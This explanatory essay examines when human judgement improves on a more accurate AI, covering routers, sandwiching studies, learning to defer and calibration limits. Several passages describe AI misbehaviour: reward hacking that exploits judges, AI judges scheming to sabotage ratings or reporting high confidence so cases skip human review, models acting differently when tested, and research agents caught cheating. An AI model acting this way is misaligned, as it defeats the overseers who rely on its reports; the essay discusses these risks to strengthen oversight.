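# Where human judgement still adds value when an AI is better at most of a task

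## What it means to supervise an AI that is better at most of the task

Supervising an AI system means judging what it produces and does, such as whether an answer is true, whether a program does what its user wanted, or whether an agent caused harm while working online. People make these judgements at three stages. During training, human raters compare a model's outputs, and the developer adjusts the model toward the ones they preferred. Before release, evaluators test the model for errors and dangerous behaviour. Once the model is in use, someone has to monitor what it does, or at least review what an automatic filter flags. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, find human judgement at all three stages, and a mistake made early tends to carry through to the later ones.

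Supervision is easy to picture while the supervisor knows more than the system. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, describes a harder case, in which a model writes code for human judges who cannot tell from reading it whether or how it will run. If the judges reward code that looks right, training will produce code that looks right, whether or not it works. A second AI could do the judging instead, but it may share the first one's blind spots.

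An AI that is better on average may still be worse on some cases. If a less accurate supervisor is right on some of the cases the AI gets wrong, and someone can identify those cases, then using both will beat using the AI alone. It is called complementarity when a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. CriticGPT, a model that points out bugs in code, made individual reviewers better but did not meet this standard. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) notes that reviewers working with it did no better than the model by itself.

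### One thousand cases

Suppose an AI and a person each judge the same 1,000 cases separately, and the right answers are known. The counts below are invented for illustration.

| | Person right | Person wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 640 | 210 |
| AI wrong | 60 | 90 |

The AI is right on 850 cases, or 85%, and the person on 700, or 70%. Anyone who saw only those two percentages would probably drop the person. What matters for the decision, though, is the pair of cells where the two disagree about as badly as they can, one right and the other wrong. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, give these cells names. Write $A=1$ when the AI is right and $H=1$ when the person is right. The opportunity is the share of cases on which the AI is wrong and the person is right:

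$$\Omega = \Pr(H=1, A=0) = 6\%$$

The risk is the share on which the AI is right and the person is wrong, so that using the person's answer would do harm:

$$R = \Pr(H=0, A=1) = 21\%$$

A router is a rule that decides, case by case, whether the person's or the AI's answer is used. Imagine a perfect one, which picks a right answer whenever either party has one. Its accuracy is the oracle ceiling. It keeps the AI's 850 right answers and adds the 60 that only the person has:

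$$O = \Pr(A=1) + \Omega = 91\%$$

Nothing rescues the 90 cases on which both are wrong.

The most that a perfect router can gain over the better party is the smaller of opportunity and risk. To see why, start from the 640 cases that both get right. The AI's accuracy is that shared block plus the risk, the person's is the shared block plus the opportunity, and the ceiling is the shared block plus both. Subtracting the better party's accuracy from the ceiling leaves the smaller cell:

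$$O - \max\{\Pr(A=1), \Pr(H=1)\} = \min\{\Omega, R\}$$

Here that is 6 percentage points. Whenever the AI is more accurate than the human, the opportunity is smaller than the risk, because risk exceeds opportunity by the gap between the two accuracies (15 points in this example).

The accuracy gap fixes only that difference. With the same 85% and 70%, the person might be right only on cases the AI also gets right. The opportunity would then be zero, and the person could not correct any of the AI's errors. Or the person might be right on all 150 of the AI's errors, and the ceiling would be 100%. The opportunity depends on how much the two sets of errors overlap. Shi and colleagues measure the overlap by comparing how often both parties are wrong with how often both would be wrong if their errors were independent. In the table, both are wrong 9% of the time, compared with 4.5% (15% times 30%)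 if their errors were independent. The extra 4.5 points reduce the opportunity from 10.5% to 6%. Measuring the opportunity therefore requires checking both parties' answers to the same cases against the correct answers.

### Finding the cases

Real routers are imperfect, which makes it hard for them to improve on the AI's accuracy. Suppose a router sends 100 of the 1,000 cases to the person and uses the AI's answer for the other 900. Sending a case to the person adds a right answer if only the person gets it right, removes one if only the AI does, and changes nothing if both are right or both are wrong.

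If the 100 cases include 30 of the 60 that only the person gets right and 40 of the 210 that only the AI gets right, the number of correct answers falls from 850 to 840, and accuracy falls to 84%. If they include 45 of the 60 and 15 of the 210, the number rises to 880 and accuracy to 88%. The person's ability is the same in both calculations, so whether consulting them helps or hurts depends on which cases are selected.

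The router that ended at 84% put half of the opportunity into a tenth of the cases, five times what a random draw would manage. (A random draw of 100 would bring about 6 cases from the opportunity and 21 from the risk, for 83.5%.) It still did worse than the AI alone because the risk in this example is three and a half times as large as the opportunity. To improve on the AI alone, a router has to catch cases from the opportunity at more than three and a half times the rate at which it catches cases from the risk. That ratio usually rises as the AI's lead grows. Finding the cases where a person knows something the AI does not is therefore a bigger part of the problem than having such a person.

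A router usually goes by the AI's own confidence. In Jain and colleagues' scheme, the designer sets a confidence threshold, accepts the AI's judgements above it, and sends the rest to people. Two properties of a confidence score are easy to mix up. Calibration means that stated confidence matches the frequency of being right, so answers given at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Discrimination is how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones. Researchers measure it by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

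An AI's confidence scores can be perfectly calibrated and still give a router no way to distinguish likely errors from likely correct answers. If the AI in the example reported 85% confidence on all 1,000 cases, its calibration would be perfect but its AUROC would be 0.5, because the 150 errors would have the same score as the 850 correct answers. Engineers can often improve calibration afterwards by rescaling the scores, but this doesn't change discrimination if the answers stay in the same order.

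Using the AI's confidence to decide which cases go to a person has a further problem, which better confidence scores only partly fix. The scores don't measure how well the person would do. The AI's confidence may be low on cases that the person finds just as hard, and when the AI is confidently wrong, the router will never send the case to anyone.

### When the person sees the AI's answer first

So far the person has judged alone. In practice, people who check AI output often have AI help. Help shown to a person before they judge is called assistance, and it can be evidence, candidate answers or a full verdict. By the ordinary measure, a person with more information may well be a better supervisor, as one would expect.

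Suppose that, with the AI's help, the person in the example now gets right 60 of the 210 cases that only the AI got right before, but follows the AI's wrong answer on 30 of the 60 that only the person got right. The person's accuracy rises from 70% to 73%, but the opportunity halves from 6% to 3% and the oracle ceiling drops from 91% to 88%. The 30 lost cases are over-reliance, which means following the AI when it is wrong on cases the person would have got right unaided. For this reason, Shi and colleagues report the person's accuracy separately for cases the AI gets right and cases it gets wrong. In the example, accuracy on the AI's errors falls from 40% to 20%, but an organisation that tracked only overall accuracy would conclude that its supervisors were getting better.

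### Who assigns, who answers, who decides

The word "supervisor" covers three jobs that need not belong to the same party. A manager divides the task and decides who handles each part. A specialist handles only the parts they are called in for. Whoever holds final authority has the right to accept, reject or stop the result. In the 1,000-case example, the router does the manager's job, and the person is a specialist who sees 100 cases.

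Either a person or an AI can be the manager or the specialist. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) covers delegation from a person to an AI, from one AI to another, and from an AI to a person. The last already happens in ride-hailing and logistics, where software assigns people's work, decides its order and sets how their performance is measured. *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (2025) describes a fuller version of the AI manager, which breaks a loosely stated goal into tasks, assigns each to a human or AI worker, monitors progress, revises the plan, and keeps a human stakeholder informed enough to step in. In *Human Tool* (2026), the AI also runs the work and calls on a person for particular parts, much as it would call on software.

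*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026) distinguishes between who performs an activity and who may approve, redirect or stop it. In AutoResearchClaw, one of the research systems the paper examines, AI agents can move the work from stage to stage by themselves, but a human researcher decides at set checkpoints whether it continues. Conversely, an agent assigned the role of critic may find a fatal flaw but have no power to stop the work.

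A person can also have formal authority without real control. Zheng and colleagues argue that human approval has substance only if the person can inspect the relevant evidence and objections, ask for more checks, and actually override the recommendation or escalate it. Otherwise the checkpoint risks becoming a formality, and the person may be blamed for outcomes they had no means to control. Zheng and colleagues add that whoever chooses which evidence and alternatives to present influences the decision without having the right to make it. This matters a good deal when an AI is the manager. If it selects 100 cases out of 1,000 for a person to review and that person signs off the whole batch, they approve 900 answers that the AI chose not to show them.

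### Scalable oversight and the sandwiching test

Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, were concerned about this problem before it became pressing. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defined scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires. Such systems hardly existed at the time, which made the problem difficult to study. The paper therefore adopted Ajeya Cotra's 2021 proposal to practise on "narrowly superhuman" models, which could already do better than many people at some particular task.

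The method is called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without help from experts or anything experts have written. When they are satisfied, the experts examine the result. Cotra's example was whether people with no clinical training could get a language model to give only sound medical advice without consulting a clinician or the medical literature. The non-experts stand in for humanity facing a more capable AI, except that in the experiment the experts can catch their mistakes.

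Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version. Participants could question a chat model but could not retrain it, and existing answer keys took the place of the experts. On MMLU, a collection of specialised exam questions, participants alone got 57% right, the model at its best 66%, and participants with the model 75%. On QuALITY, where they had five minutes to answer a question about a story of some 5,000 words, the figures were 49%, 67% and 77%. Both tasks therefore showed complementarity, but the results come from only eight people, four per task, after the researchers excluded two who scored higher than the model on their own. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, which no real supervisor of a superior system would. They were also overconfident. Pooled answers with the maximum confidence of 99% were right 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY.

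Later work has made the MMLU result look less like oversight. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, went back to the transcripts and found that participants did best on questions where they had not consulted the model at all, and that longer conversations were associated with wrong answers. They suspect that participants answered when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. A participant who does this is acting as a router, in the terms used above, with their own knowledge as the signal. Routing can raise the pair's score while the model still misses things that ordinary people know, but the gain shrinks as the model learns those things, and the person does not check the model on questions they cannot answer themselves. The evidence is only suggestive, since short conversations may simply reflect easy questions. The pattern was absent on QuALITY,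 as one would expect, because participants had no time to read the story and so could not know the answer beforehand. They reported asking the model for quotations and checking them against the text, which does sound like supervision.

Recchia and colleagues also ran their own trials, using models that are now old. In a preliminary trial with 192 people, GPT-3.5 alone scored 75%, while people who could converse with it scored 69%. Their main experiment gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each on law, surgery and translation from the constructed language Lojban, along with GPT-4's answers and time to research them online. Half of the participants also received research guidance from GPT-4. The guidance did not help overall, and both groups became more confident in the model's answers after their research, including the wrong ones. The experiment tested only simple methods of this kind, not more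 elaborate ones such as debates between two models before a human judge.

Researchers still use sandwiching. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), non-experts describe the software they want in everyday language, a model builds it, and an expert who had no part in the building evaluates it. Some researchers now prefer to call the field "amplified oversight" because, as Jain and colleagues explain, "scalable" can also suggest merely getting through a large number of outputs. A serious difficulty is that sandwiching needs experts who can reliably judge the model's work, and they become scarcer as models improve. Where trustworthy reference answers exist, studies of complementarity don't need these experts and can record whether the human or the model was right in each case. But according to *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues,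 2026), researchers have yet to identify the specific tasks on which human judgement adds anything to that of the most capable models.

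## Arguments about what people can still contribute

Since nobody has yet identified the tasks on which human judgement improves on the most capable models, the case for keeping people involved rests mainly on general arguments. Jain and colleagues offer three: an AI's abilities are uneven, people are the authority on human values, and an AI judge may be less trustworthy than a human one. Economists also point to comparative advantage, which could leave people with work even if an AI were better at everything.

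Any of these arguments could correctly show that the person is needed somewhere without giving a router any way to determine where.

### Uneven ability

Researchers call an AI's abilities "jagged" when it beats people in a field overall but does worse than they do on particular problems. This gives some reason to expect that people can still contribute, but not a way to identify the problems where they can. Jain and colleagues suggest using the AI's own confidence to find them, as they did in their fact-checking experiment, though this may work better on some tasks than others.

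The argument is stronger for training than for ordinary use. A model trained on an AI judge's scores will drift towards whatever scores well, including work that exploits the judge's mistakes (reward hacking). In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, the AI was wrong on 150, and the person was right on 60 of those. If training filled the AI judge's workload with outputs like those 150, the share of cases where the person is right and the AI is wrong would rise from 6% towards 40%. Jain and colleagues suggest that a team of people and AIs may be harder to exploit than either alone, because a trick that works on one may fail on the other. But once the person's verdicts also count, training will favour outputs that fool both, like the 90 cases that neither got right.

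The obvious objection is that an AI's weak spots disappear. Any list of them goes out of date quickly, partly because developers can use it to fix them. Jain and colleagues accept this, calling complementarity a "moving target" and concluding that researchers need a process they can repeat on each new model. People's skills also change. Raters in their experiments got better with practice, but people who hand a task over may lose the skill of judging it. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) warns against assuming that human oversight maintains itself.

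It will also get harder to tell whether there are still cases where people do better than the AI. Finding them requires correct answers to compare with, and Jain and colleagues expect these to become harder to collect from experts as models improve. For some questions, such as moral ones, there may already be no good way to collect them. Failing to find such cases would then be weak evidence that there are none.

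### Setting a standard and applying it

The argument from values does not depend on the AI having any weakness. Jain and colleagues hold that human preferences define a "slice" of the data on which people are, by definition, more accurate than any AI. They add that values keep changing, and that an AI is unlikely to work out what people want in completely new situations without consulting them. If people really were right by definition, a router could recognise this type of case and send it to a person, who could not be wrong about it.

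Each person is, at most, right by definition about their own preference, and other people may disagree. Suppose 70% of people, after thinking it over, would want a chatbot to refuse a certain request, and 30% would want it to comply. If the majority's view counts as the correct answer, a person chosen at random gives it 70% of the time, while an AI that has learned to predict the majority gives it every time.

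A single person's preferences can conflict. Someone may tell a news app that they want serious reporting and then mostly open the gossip. An AI that has seen both the request and the clicks might predict what they would want on reflection better than they could say offhand. But prediction alone can't establish whether the request, the clicks or the reflection ought to count, because that is a choice about what to aim for.

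A reader raised a similar objection in the comments on a post about this work by Bridgers, Jain and colleagues. The reader pointed out that people give different answers in different contexts, and that someone asked about their own earlier answer may reject it, perhaps even in favour of an AI's. Bridgers replied for the group that "accuracy" had been a misleading word. They meant that people are the source of information about human values, however hard it may be to get that information out of them, and the reader agreed with this.

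This claim is much weaker, though, because people can set a standard without being good at applying it. A diner who wants meals under 600 calories has set a standard, and nobody else can overrule that preference, but a nutrition database will apply it better than the diner can by looking at the plate. In the example of the 1,000 cases, the diner decides which answers are right and may still get only 70% of them.

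In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) recommend that people supply the intent, machines carry it out, and people then verify the result and take on the liability. The argument from values supports having people supply the intent, but it gives no reason to think that they will verify the result better than machines once they have made that intent clear.

Working out what people value takes effort, and AI can help. Bridgers sketched how people might write a constitution, a set of written principles for an AI to follow. Carefully selected people would deliberate over a series of questions, and the AI would turn their answers into a draft and show how it would apply in different situations. The people would then criticise the draft, and the AI could challenge criticisms that contradicted what they had said earlier. Their objections would bring out values and exceptions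 that the first round had missed.

The critic doubted that people would be needed in the long run even to review an AI's proposals. A review committee is a physical system, so an AI good enough at predicting physical systems could predict the committee's verdict without convening it. Bridgers asked how anyone would know that the prediction was accurate. Checking it would require some human input, and would have to continue because values change.

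This seems a good answer, but it could leave people with a very small role. If an AI's predictions agree with people's actual judgements 95% of the time, a random sample of 1,000 decisions is enough to estimate that rate to within about 1.4 percentage points. The sample doesn't need to be larger if the AI makes a hundred million decisions instead of a hundred thousand. People could therefore be indispensable while judging almost none of the decisions. A larger role would have to come from the completely new situations, which someone must first recognise as new, or from failures too rare to show up in a random sample. An AI could also learn to behave differently when it is being trained or tested, a possibility Bridgers raised, and then good results on the sample would not be reassuring.

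### A judge with different faults

Jain and colleagues' argument from trust starts with the risk that an AI judge might scheme, meaning that it secretly pursues its own aims, and sabotage its ratings. People scheme too, but Jain and colleagues point out that societies have far more experience of deciding which people to trust and of guarding against the bad ones. Stefano Soatto, a computer scientist at UCLA and Amazon Web Services, told Axios in *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* (2025) that we are used to trusting people, but "not all humans are trustworthy".

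The argument requires only that people and AIs fail on different occasions, not that people be more trustworthy or more accurate. Suppose an AI judge misses 10% of a model's harmful outputs, a person misses 30%, and either can raise the alarm. If their misses are independent, only 3% of the harmful outputs get past both. Suppose instead that the second judge is another AI, which also misses 10% but shares eight in ten of the first judge's misses. Then 8% get past both. The person is therefore a more useful addition than the second AI, despite being a much worse judge, provided somebody can deal with the extra false alarms.

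AI judges may well miss the same problems, since developers train them on similar data by similar methods, and sometimes the judge is the same model as the one being judged. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, built AI research agents on Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic reports that they had Claude Opus 4.8 read about 1,600 of the agents' transcripts to catch cheating, and it found attempts in 39. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that this was most of the cheating, because the model's attempts still tend to show in its written reasoning, but it warns that this might not hold for future models. The count leaves out any cheating that the model fails to recognise.

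A person's misses may not be independent of an AI's, though this has to be tested. Some cases are hard for everyone, like the 90 in the 1,000 that both got wrong. If the person in the harmful-outputs example missed everything the AI missed, adding them would catch no more harmful outputs.

People are also open to persuasion. Someone who reads the AI's reasoning before judging is no longer an independent check, and participants in Recchia and colleagues' study grew more confident even in the model's wrong answers. The critic of Bridgers and colleagues argued that an AI system is easier to manipulate when real people control it than when the control is built into its own decision-making. Bridgers conceded that human control is risky, but thought that giving the AI all the control was risky too.

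Concern about trust is a reason to send people the cases where an AI judge might have something to gain, such as an evaluation of its own successor. It is also a reason not to rely on the usual router, which sends people the cases where the AI reports low confidence. A dishonest judge could let something through by reporting high confidence, and the case would never reach a person. To protect against this, people need to choose some of the cases themselves or draw them at random.

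### Comparative advantage

Comparative advantage differs from the other arguments in that it would apply even if the opportunity were zero. When capacity is scarce, the principle assigns each job to whoever gives up least by doing it, and the person who gives up least need not be good at the job. Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, applied it to a world in which AI is better than people at everything. Suppose an office has one hour of an AI's time and one hour of a person's, and two kinds of work to do:

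| | Analyses per hour | Letters per hour |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 60 | 20 |
| Person | 1 | 5 |

The AI is faster than the person at both analyses and letters. But in the time each takes to write a letter, the AI could do three analyses and the person only a fifth of one. Say the office needs five letters in an hour. If the AI writes them, it spends 15 minutes on them and produces 45 analyses in the time left, and the person adds one, for a total of 46. If the person writes them, the AI produces 60 analyses, 14 more.

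This depends on the AI having only one hour. If the office could buy another 15 minutes of AI time for less than the person's hourly wage, it would do that instead. *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* therefore claims only that people keep good jobs if something limits the amount of AI without limiting people, such as a shortage of computing power or restrictions on the energy and land that data centres may use. Econlib treats the difference between the two limits, time for people and computing power for AI, as enough to preserve a role for people. Critics think this difference may not last. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* objects that the model relies on simplifying assumptions that fail in a world with very strong AI. In *Conversation with Noah Smith*, Smith's questioner suggests that the overriding long-term aim would be to build more computing capacity, which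 would remove the limit that protects people.

People might also keep their work but find that it isn't worth much. In the example, the person's hour frees 15 minutes of AI time, so the office has no reason to pay more for that hour than those 15 minutes are worth. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) reaches a similar result for a whole economy in which computing power can do all valuable work. Wages converge to the opportunity cost of the computing resources needed to do the same work, and any work left exclusively to people is "supplementary", meaning growth can proceed unhindered without it. If overseeing AI turned out to be essential to growth, it would be among the work that Restrepo expects the economy to automate.

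The principle applies less well to checking work than to producing it. If a person writes a letter, the office has one more letter, which may be usable even if it is clumsy. But a person who checks something the AI has already checked doesn't add a second verdict in the same way. If the two disagree, the office has to choose between them, and without some way to tell which is right, it should choose the AI's.

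The person could instead check things that the AI has no time for. Whether that helps depends on what mistakes cost. Let $b$ be the benefit of a right verdict compared with leaving the item unchecked, and $c$ the harm done by a wrong one. A verdict from someone who is right with probability $p$ is worth having only if

$$p\,b > (1-p)\,c, \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{c}{b} < \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The person in the 1,000 cases is right 70% of the time, so their verdicts do more good than harm only if a wrong verdict does less than about 2.3 times as much harm as a right one does good. For the AI, which is right 85% of the time, the limit is about 5.7. If the harm is four times the good, the AI's verdicts are worth having and the person's are worse than none, however cheap the person's time. Comparative advantage can therefore give people a role in low-stakes checking when AI time is short, but most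 people would want human oversight in high-stakes checking.

Catalini and colleagues argue that AI makes the capacity to carry out work abundant, while the human capacity to verify that work remains scarce. They see a widening gap between what AI agents can do and what people have the resources to check, and warn that output nobody has properly checked will build up as a hidden debt. On this view, people should save their checking for where it matters most. That is sensible advice if people can check the work competently, but the scarcity of human checking does not guarantee that they can.

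### How long the human part will last

Many people expect the human contribution to shrink, some to very little. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes software engineering is already in its "centaur phase", when a person and a machine together beat either alone. In a podcast interview quoted in *Nothing to Check*, he warned that this phase "may be very brief". An article on UX Tigers, usability researcher Jakob Nielsen's site, argues that human involvement already makes an AI's results worse in many analytical tasks, and that people should move up to strategy and let superior systems work without interference.

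Chen and colleagues' results with AI research agents fit this expectation. The agents' best methods for reducing problems such as deception outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers, though the researchers, unlike the agents, could not revise their methods after seeing results. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not help. But benchmarks had already defined success, so the results are evidence about who is better at finding methods and provide little evidence about who should decide what a safe model is.

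Some plans for oversight divide the work this way. In *Foundation Models for Oversight*, Steinhardt (2026) proposes that Transluce, an AI research organisation, train an AI to investigate other AIs. People would ask it questions, such as whether a model has an objective it wouldn't disclose. The system would help turn each question into a testable criterion, then produce data that meets it. The AI would therefore do most of the checking and part of the work of specifying what to check. Steinhardt also requires that people have good reason to trust the results, which again raises the problem that an AI judge may share the faults of the AI it judges.

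Unger and Narayanan (2026), in *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, reject the idea that AI inherently leads to full automation. They argue that developers can also build it to extend what people and teams can do, and that too much research now goes into replacing people. If they are right, the human role may be shrinking partly because few researchers are trying to expand it. Jain and colleagues, who take a similar view, expect AI alone to outperform human-AI teams by default, and warn that this would leave little reason to keep people in most decisions.

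Rishub Jain has since left Google DeepMind to work on the problem full time. In 2026 he founded Sampura Research, a London nonprofit, with Joshua Jacob and Alex Adams. Goodtech's *Laisser l'IA contrôler l'IA est une illusion selon des ex-Googlers* (2026) describes all three as former DeepMind researchers. The grant-maker Coefficient Giving is backing Sampura with $11 million, $7 million of it for the first year. The founders think that people will have complementary strengths for many years, even if the human role shrinks as AI improves, and that AI developers make too little use of those strengths now. They observe that most research on scalable oversight uses language models as stand-ins for human judges, partly because this is cheaper and faster.

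Bloomberg's account of Sampura's founding, carried in Deccan Chronicle as *Former Google Researchers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid to Prevent Rogue Models* (2026), includes the opposing view that studies suggest AI can already outperform people at spotting vulnerabilities in models, and that its lead may widen. A wider average lead would not by itself refute Sampura's case, because human oversight could still help if people's errors were partly independent of the AI's. But the founders make a stronger claim than they need, that oversight by trusted people is a layer of defence uncorrelated with the AI's, and measurements could show this to be false.

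In its first six months, Sampura plans to focus on building better judges. It defines a judge as a person, an AI or a combination of the two that assesses whether an AI's behaviour in a conversation or a longer task was correct and aligned. It plans to maintain a public leaderboard of judges and use it to improve them. Verification also depends on a specification of what the judge should look for. Sampura acknowledges that even a perfect judge would reward bad behaviour if the specification were wrong or incomplete, and it plans to extend its research to specifications later.

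Sampura may not be able to postpone the questions on which people disagree. Readers of its announcement pointed out that reasonable people disagree about the right verdict on some of the problems it wants judges to catch, such as cultural bias or dependence on AI companions. One reader asked about cases in which people's stated preferences conflict with their revealed ones, or with their views on how a judge should reason. A leaderboard needs an answer key, and Sampura would have to decide whose standard the key follows on these questions before it could score judges on them.

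## Mathematical conditions for a person to improve on a better AI

A router would be easy to design if its designer knew each party's chance of being right on every case. Write $p_H(x)$ for the person's chance of being right on case $x$, $p_A(x)$ for the AI's, and $k(x)$ for the cost of asking the person, in units where a wrong answer costs 1. The ideal rule is to use the person's answer whenever

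$$p_H(x) - k(x) > p_A(x).$$

No other router can do better with the same information. The choice on one case doesn't affect the others, so making the better choice on each case gives the best total. That choice doesn't depend on the person's or the AI's average accuracy.

Here $x$ is the information the router has about a case, so $p_H(x)$ and $p_A(x)$ are averages over all cases with the same $x$. The ideal rule uses the person only if the router can recognise a group of cases on which the person is more accurate than the AI, so it usually falls short of the oracle ceiling. Take again the 1,000 cases on which the AI is right 85% of the time and the person 70%. If the router has only the subject of each case, and the AI leads by 15 points in every subject, the ideal rule never uses the person and misses the 60 cases that only the person gets right. But if the router can identify 100 cases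 on which the person is right 70 times and the AI 40 times, using the person there adds 30 right answers and raises accuracy to 88%.

### Learning when to defer

In practice someone has to estimate these probabilities. An older approach, rejection learning, lets a model decline a case for a fixed penalty, so it declines whenever its confidence is low enough, no matter who will receive the case. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) replaced the fixed penalty with the actual loss of the person who takes over, and called this learning to defer. Its example is a melanoma screening model that does badly on non-pigmented melanoma. Rejection learning would send those cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should answer despite its low confidence. Madras and colleagues prove that the two approaches coincide when the person's loss is the same on every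 case, so anyone who routes cases by the AI's confidence alone is in effect assuming a constant loss.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed how to train one network both to answer and to decide when to defer. It has an output for each possible answer and one for "defer". Training raises the output for the correct answer on every example, and also raises "defer" on examples the expert got right. With enough data and a flexible enough network, "defer" is the highest output exactly where the expert is at least as likely to be right as the network's best answer. This is the ideal rule when consulting the expert has no cost. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) adds a cost, written as a weight on the expert's errors plus a fixed charge for each consultation.

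An alternative is to train one model to answer and another to predict whether the expert will be right, then compare their confidence. With unlimited data and flexible models, this leads to the same rule, but with little data it can do much worse. Mozannar and Sontag simulated an expert who classified five of ten image classes perfectly and guessed on the rest. After 2,000 training images, the separate models reached 62% accuracy and the joint one 70%. Joint training also lets a model with limited capacity use it mainly for the cases the expert finds hard. People who supervise a finished AI can't get this second benefit, because they can train a router but not the AI.

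Most of the experts in these experiments were simulated. For the most realistic one, Mozannar and Sontag drew answers from the labels that about fifty people had given each image. This expert alone was right 95.2% of the time. The trained system reached 96.3% and sent the expert about half of the images, while comparing separate confidence scores gave 95.1%, slightly worse than the expert alone. Because the gain was modest and the expert was very accurate, this is weak evidence that the method can find the strengths of someone who is worse than the AI at most of the task.

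For each training case, the method needs the information the router will see, the correct answer and the expert's answer. The AI's answer is easy to add. The expert has to answer cases of every kind, including those where the AI's confidence appears high, because a log of the cases an existing router sent to people has no expert answers for the cases it left to the AI. Madras and colleagues suggest pooling answers from many people, whose decisions tend to follow common patterns. This makes the data easier to collect, but the router then learns a typical reviewer's strengths, which may differ from those of the reviewer on duty.

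Getting enough data to identify where a person outperforms the AI can be a serious obstacle. Suppose that in one group of cases, the person is right and the AI wrong 12% of the time, while the AI is right and the person wrong 8% of the time. The person's accuracy is then 4 percentage points higher. In a sample of 100 such cases, the person's expected lead is 4 cases, with a standard error of about 4.5, so the AI could easily appear to be ahead. The expected lead reaches twice its standard error only at about 500 cases from that group. A designer comparing dozens of possible groups needs many times more cases, all with trustworthy correct answers.

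### What calibrated confidence cannot guarantee

Using the two parties' stated confidence to decide between them would be much easier. But Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that this isn't safe even when both parties are calibrated, meaning that each knows how often it is right at each level of confidence.

Peng and colleagues' theorem concerns yes/no questions. Each judge reports a probability $P_i$ that the answer is yes, and is calibrated if $\Pr(Y=1 \mid P_i = p) = p$ for every $p$ they report. A judge working alone answers yes above 0.5 and no below it. A collaboration strategy is any fixed rule that turns the judges' probabilities into a single yes or no, such as averaging them or following the more confident judge. A strategy is reliable if it is at least as accurate as the least accurate judge in every setting with calibrated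 judges. It is non-collaborative if it always gives the same judge's answer, except possibly when another judge reports exactly 0 or 1. If the judge it follows reports exactly 0.5, it must also break the tie the same way each time. The theorem is that every reliable strategy is non-collaborative.

Reliability is a very low standard, because it requires only that the pair do no worse than its weaker member. Sensible rules can still fail to meet it. The table describes two invented settings of 20 cases each.

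| Judge 1 reports | Judge 2 reports | Cases | True answer yes, setting A | True answer yes, setting B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 12 | 12 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

In both settings, Judge 1 reports 0.8 on 15 cases, of which 12 are yes, and 0.4 on five cases, of which two are yes, so Judge 1 is perfectly calibrated. Judge 1 alone is right on 12 of the 15 and three of the five, or 75% overall, and the same is true of Judge 2.

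Suppose we follow whichever judge is more confident. A report of 0.8 is further from 0.5 than a report of 0.4, so this rule answers yes on all six disagreements. In setting A, the correct answer to all six is no. The rule is also wrong on the two cases where both judges report 0.4, so it gets 12 of 20 right, or 60%. Averaging the probabilities gives the same answers.

In setting A, following the *less* confident judge is better and gets 90%. In setting B, that rule gets only 70%, worse than either judge alone, while following the more confident judge gets 80%. The judges make the same reports equally often in both settings, so however long someone studied the reports, they could not tell which rule to use without also seeing the correct answers.

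For any rule that sometimes overrules each judge, the proof constructs a setting in which the rule does worse than both. Suppose the rule answers yes when Judge 1 reports 0.8 and Judge 2 reports 0.4, so that it overrules Judge 2. Three cases get these reports, and their true answer is no. There are also 12 yes cases that Judge 1 can't tell apart from those three but Judge 2 recognises with certainty, and two yes cases that Judge 2 can't tell apart from them but Judge 1 recognises with certainty. Judge 1's 0.8 is then calibrated (12 of 15 are yes), and so is Judge 2's 0.4 (two of five). The rule is wrong on the three no cases, so it gets at most 14 of the 17 right, which is no better than Judge 1, who gets 14, and worse than Judge 2, who gets 15.

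If the rule overrules Judge 1 on some other pair of reports, it does worse than Judge 1 and no better than Judge 2 in a setting built the same way. An equal mix of the two settings keeps both judges calibrated and makes the rule worse than both. The only rules that avoid this are those that never overrule one of the judges, and such a rule always follows that judge.

Calibration fails here because it describes each judge's reports separately. In setting A, when Judge 1 reports 0.8, the report is right 80% of the time overall, but always right when Judge 2 also reports 0.8 and never right when Judge 2 reports 0.4. Routing requires knowing how often each party is right given what the other has reported. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) treats calibration as a matter of degree, ranging from calibration only overall to calibration within each of many finer groups of cases,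 and traces how this affects both combining and delegating.

The exception is a calibrated judge who reports exactly 0 or 1, because that judge is always right, whatever the other judge reports. Peng and colleagues suggest a form of collaboration based on this, in which one party decides by default and the other overrides only obvious mistakes. This suits a supervisor who is less accurate than the AI, since they only have to notice plainly absurd answers and don't have to settle difficult cases.

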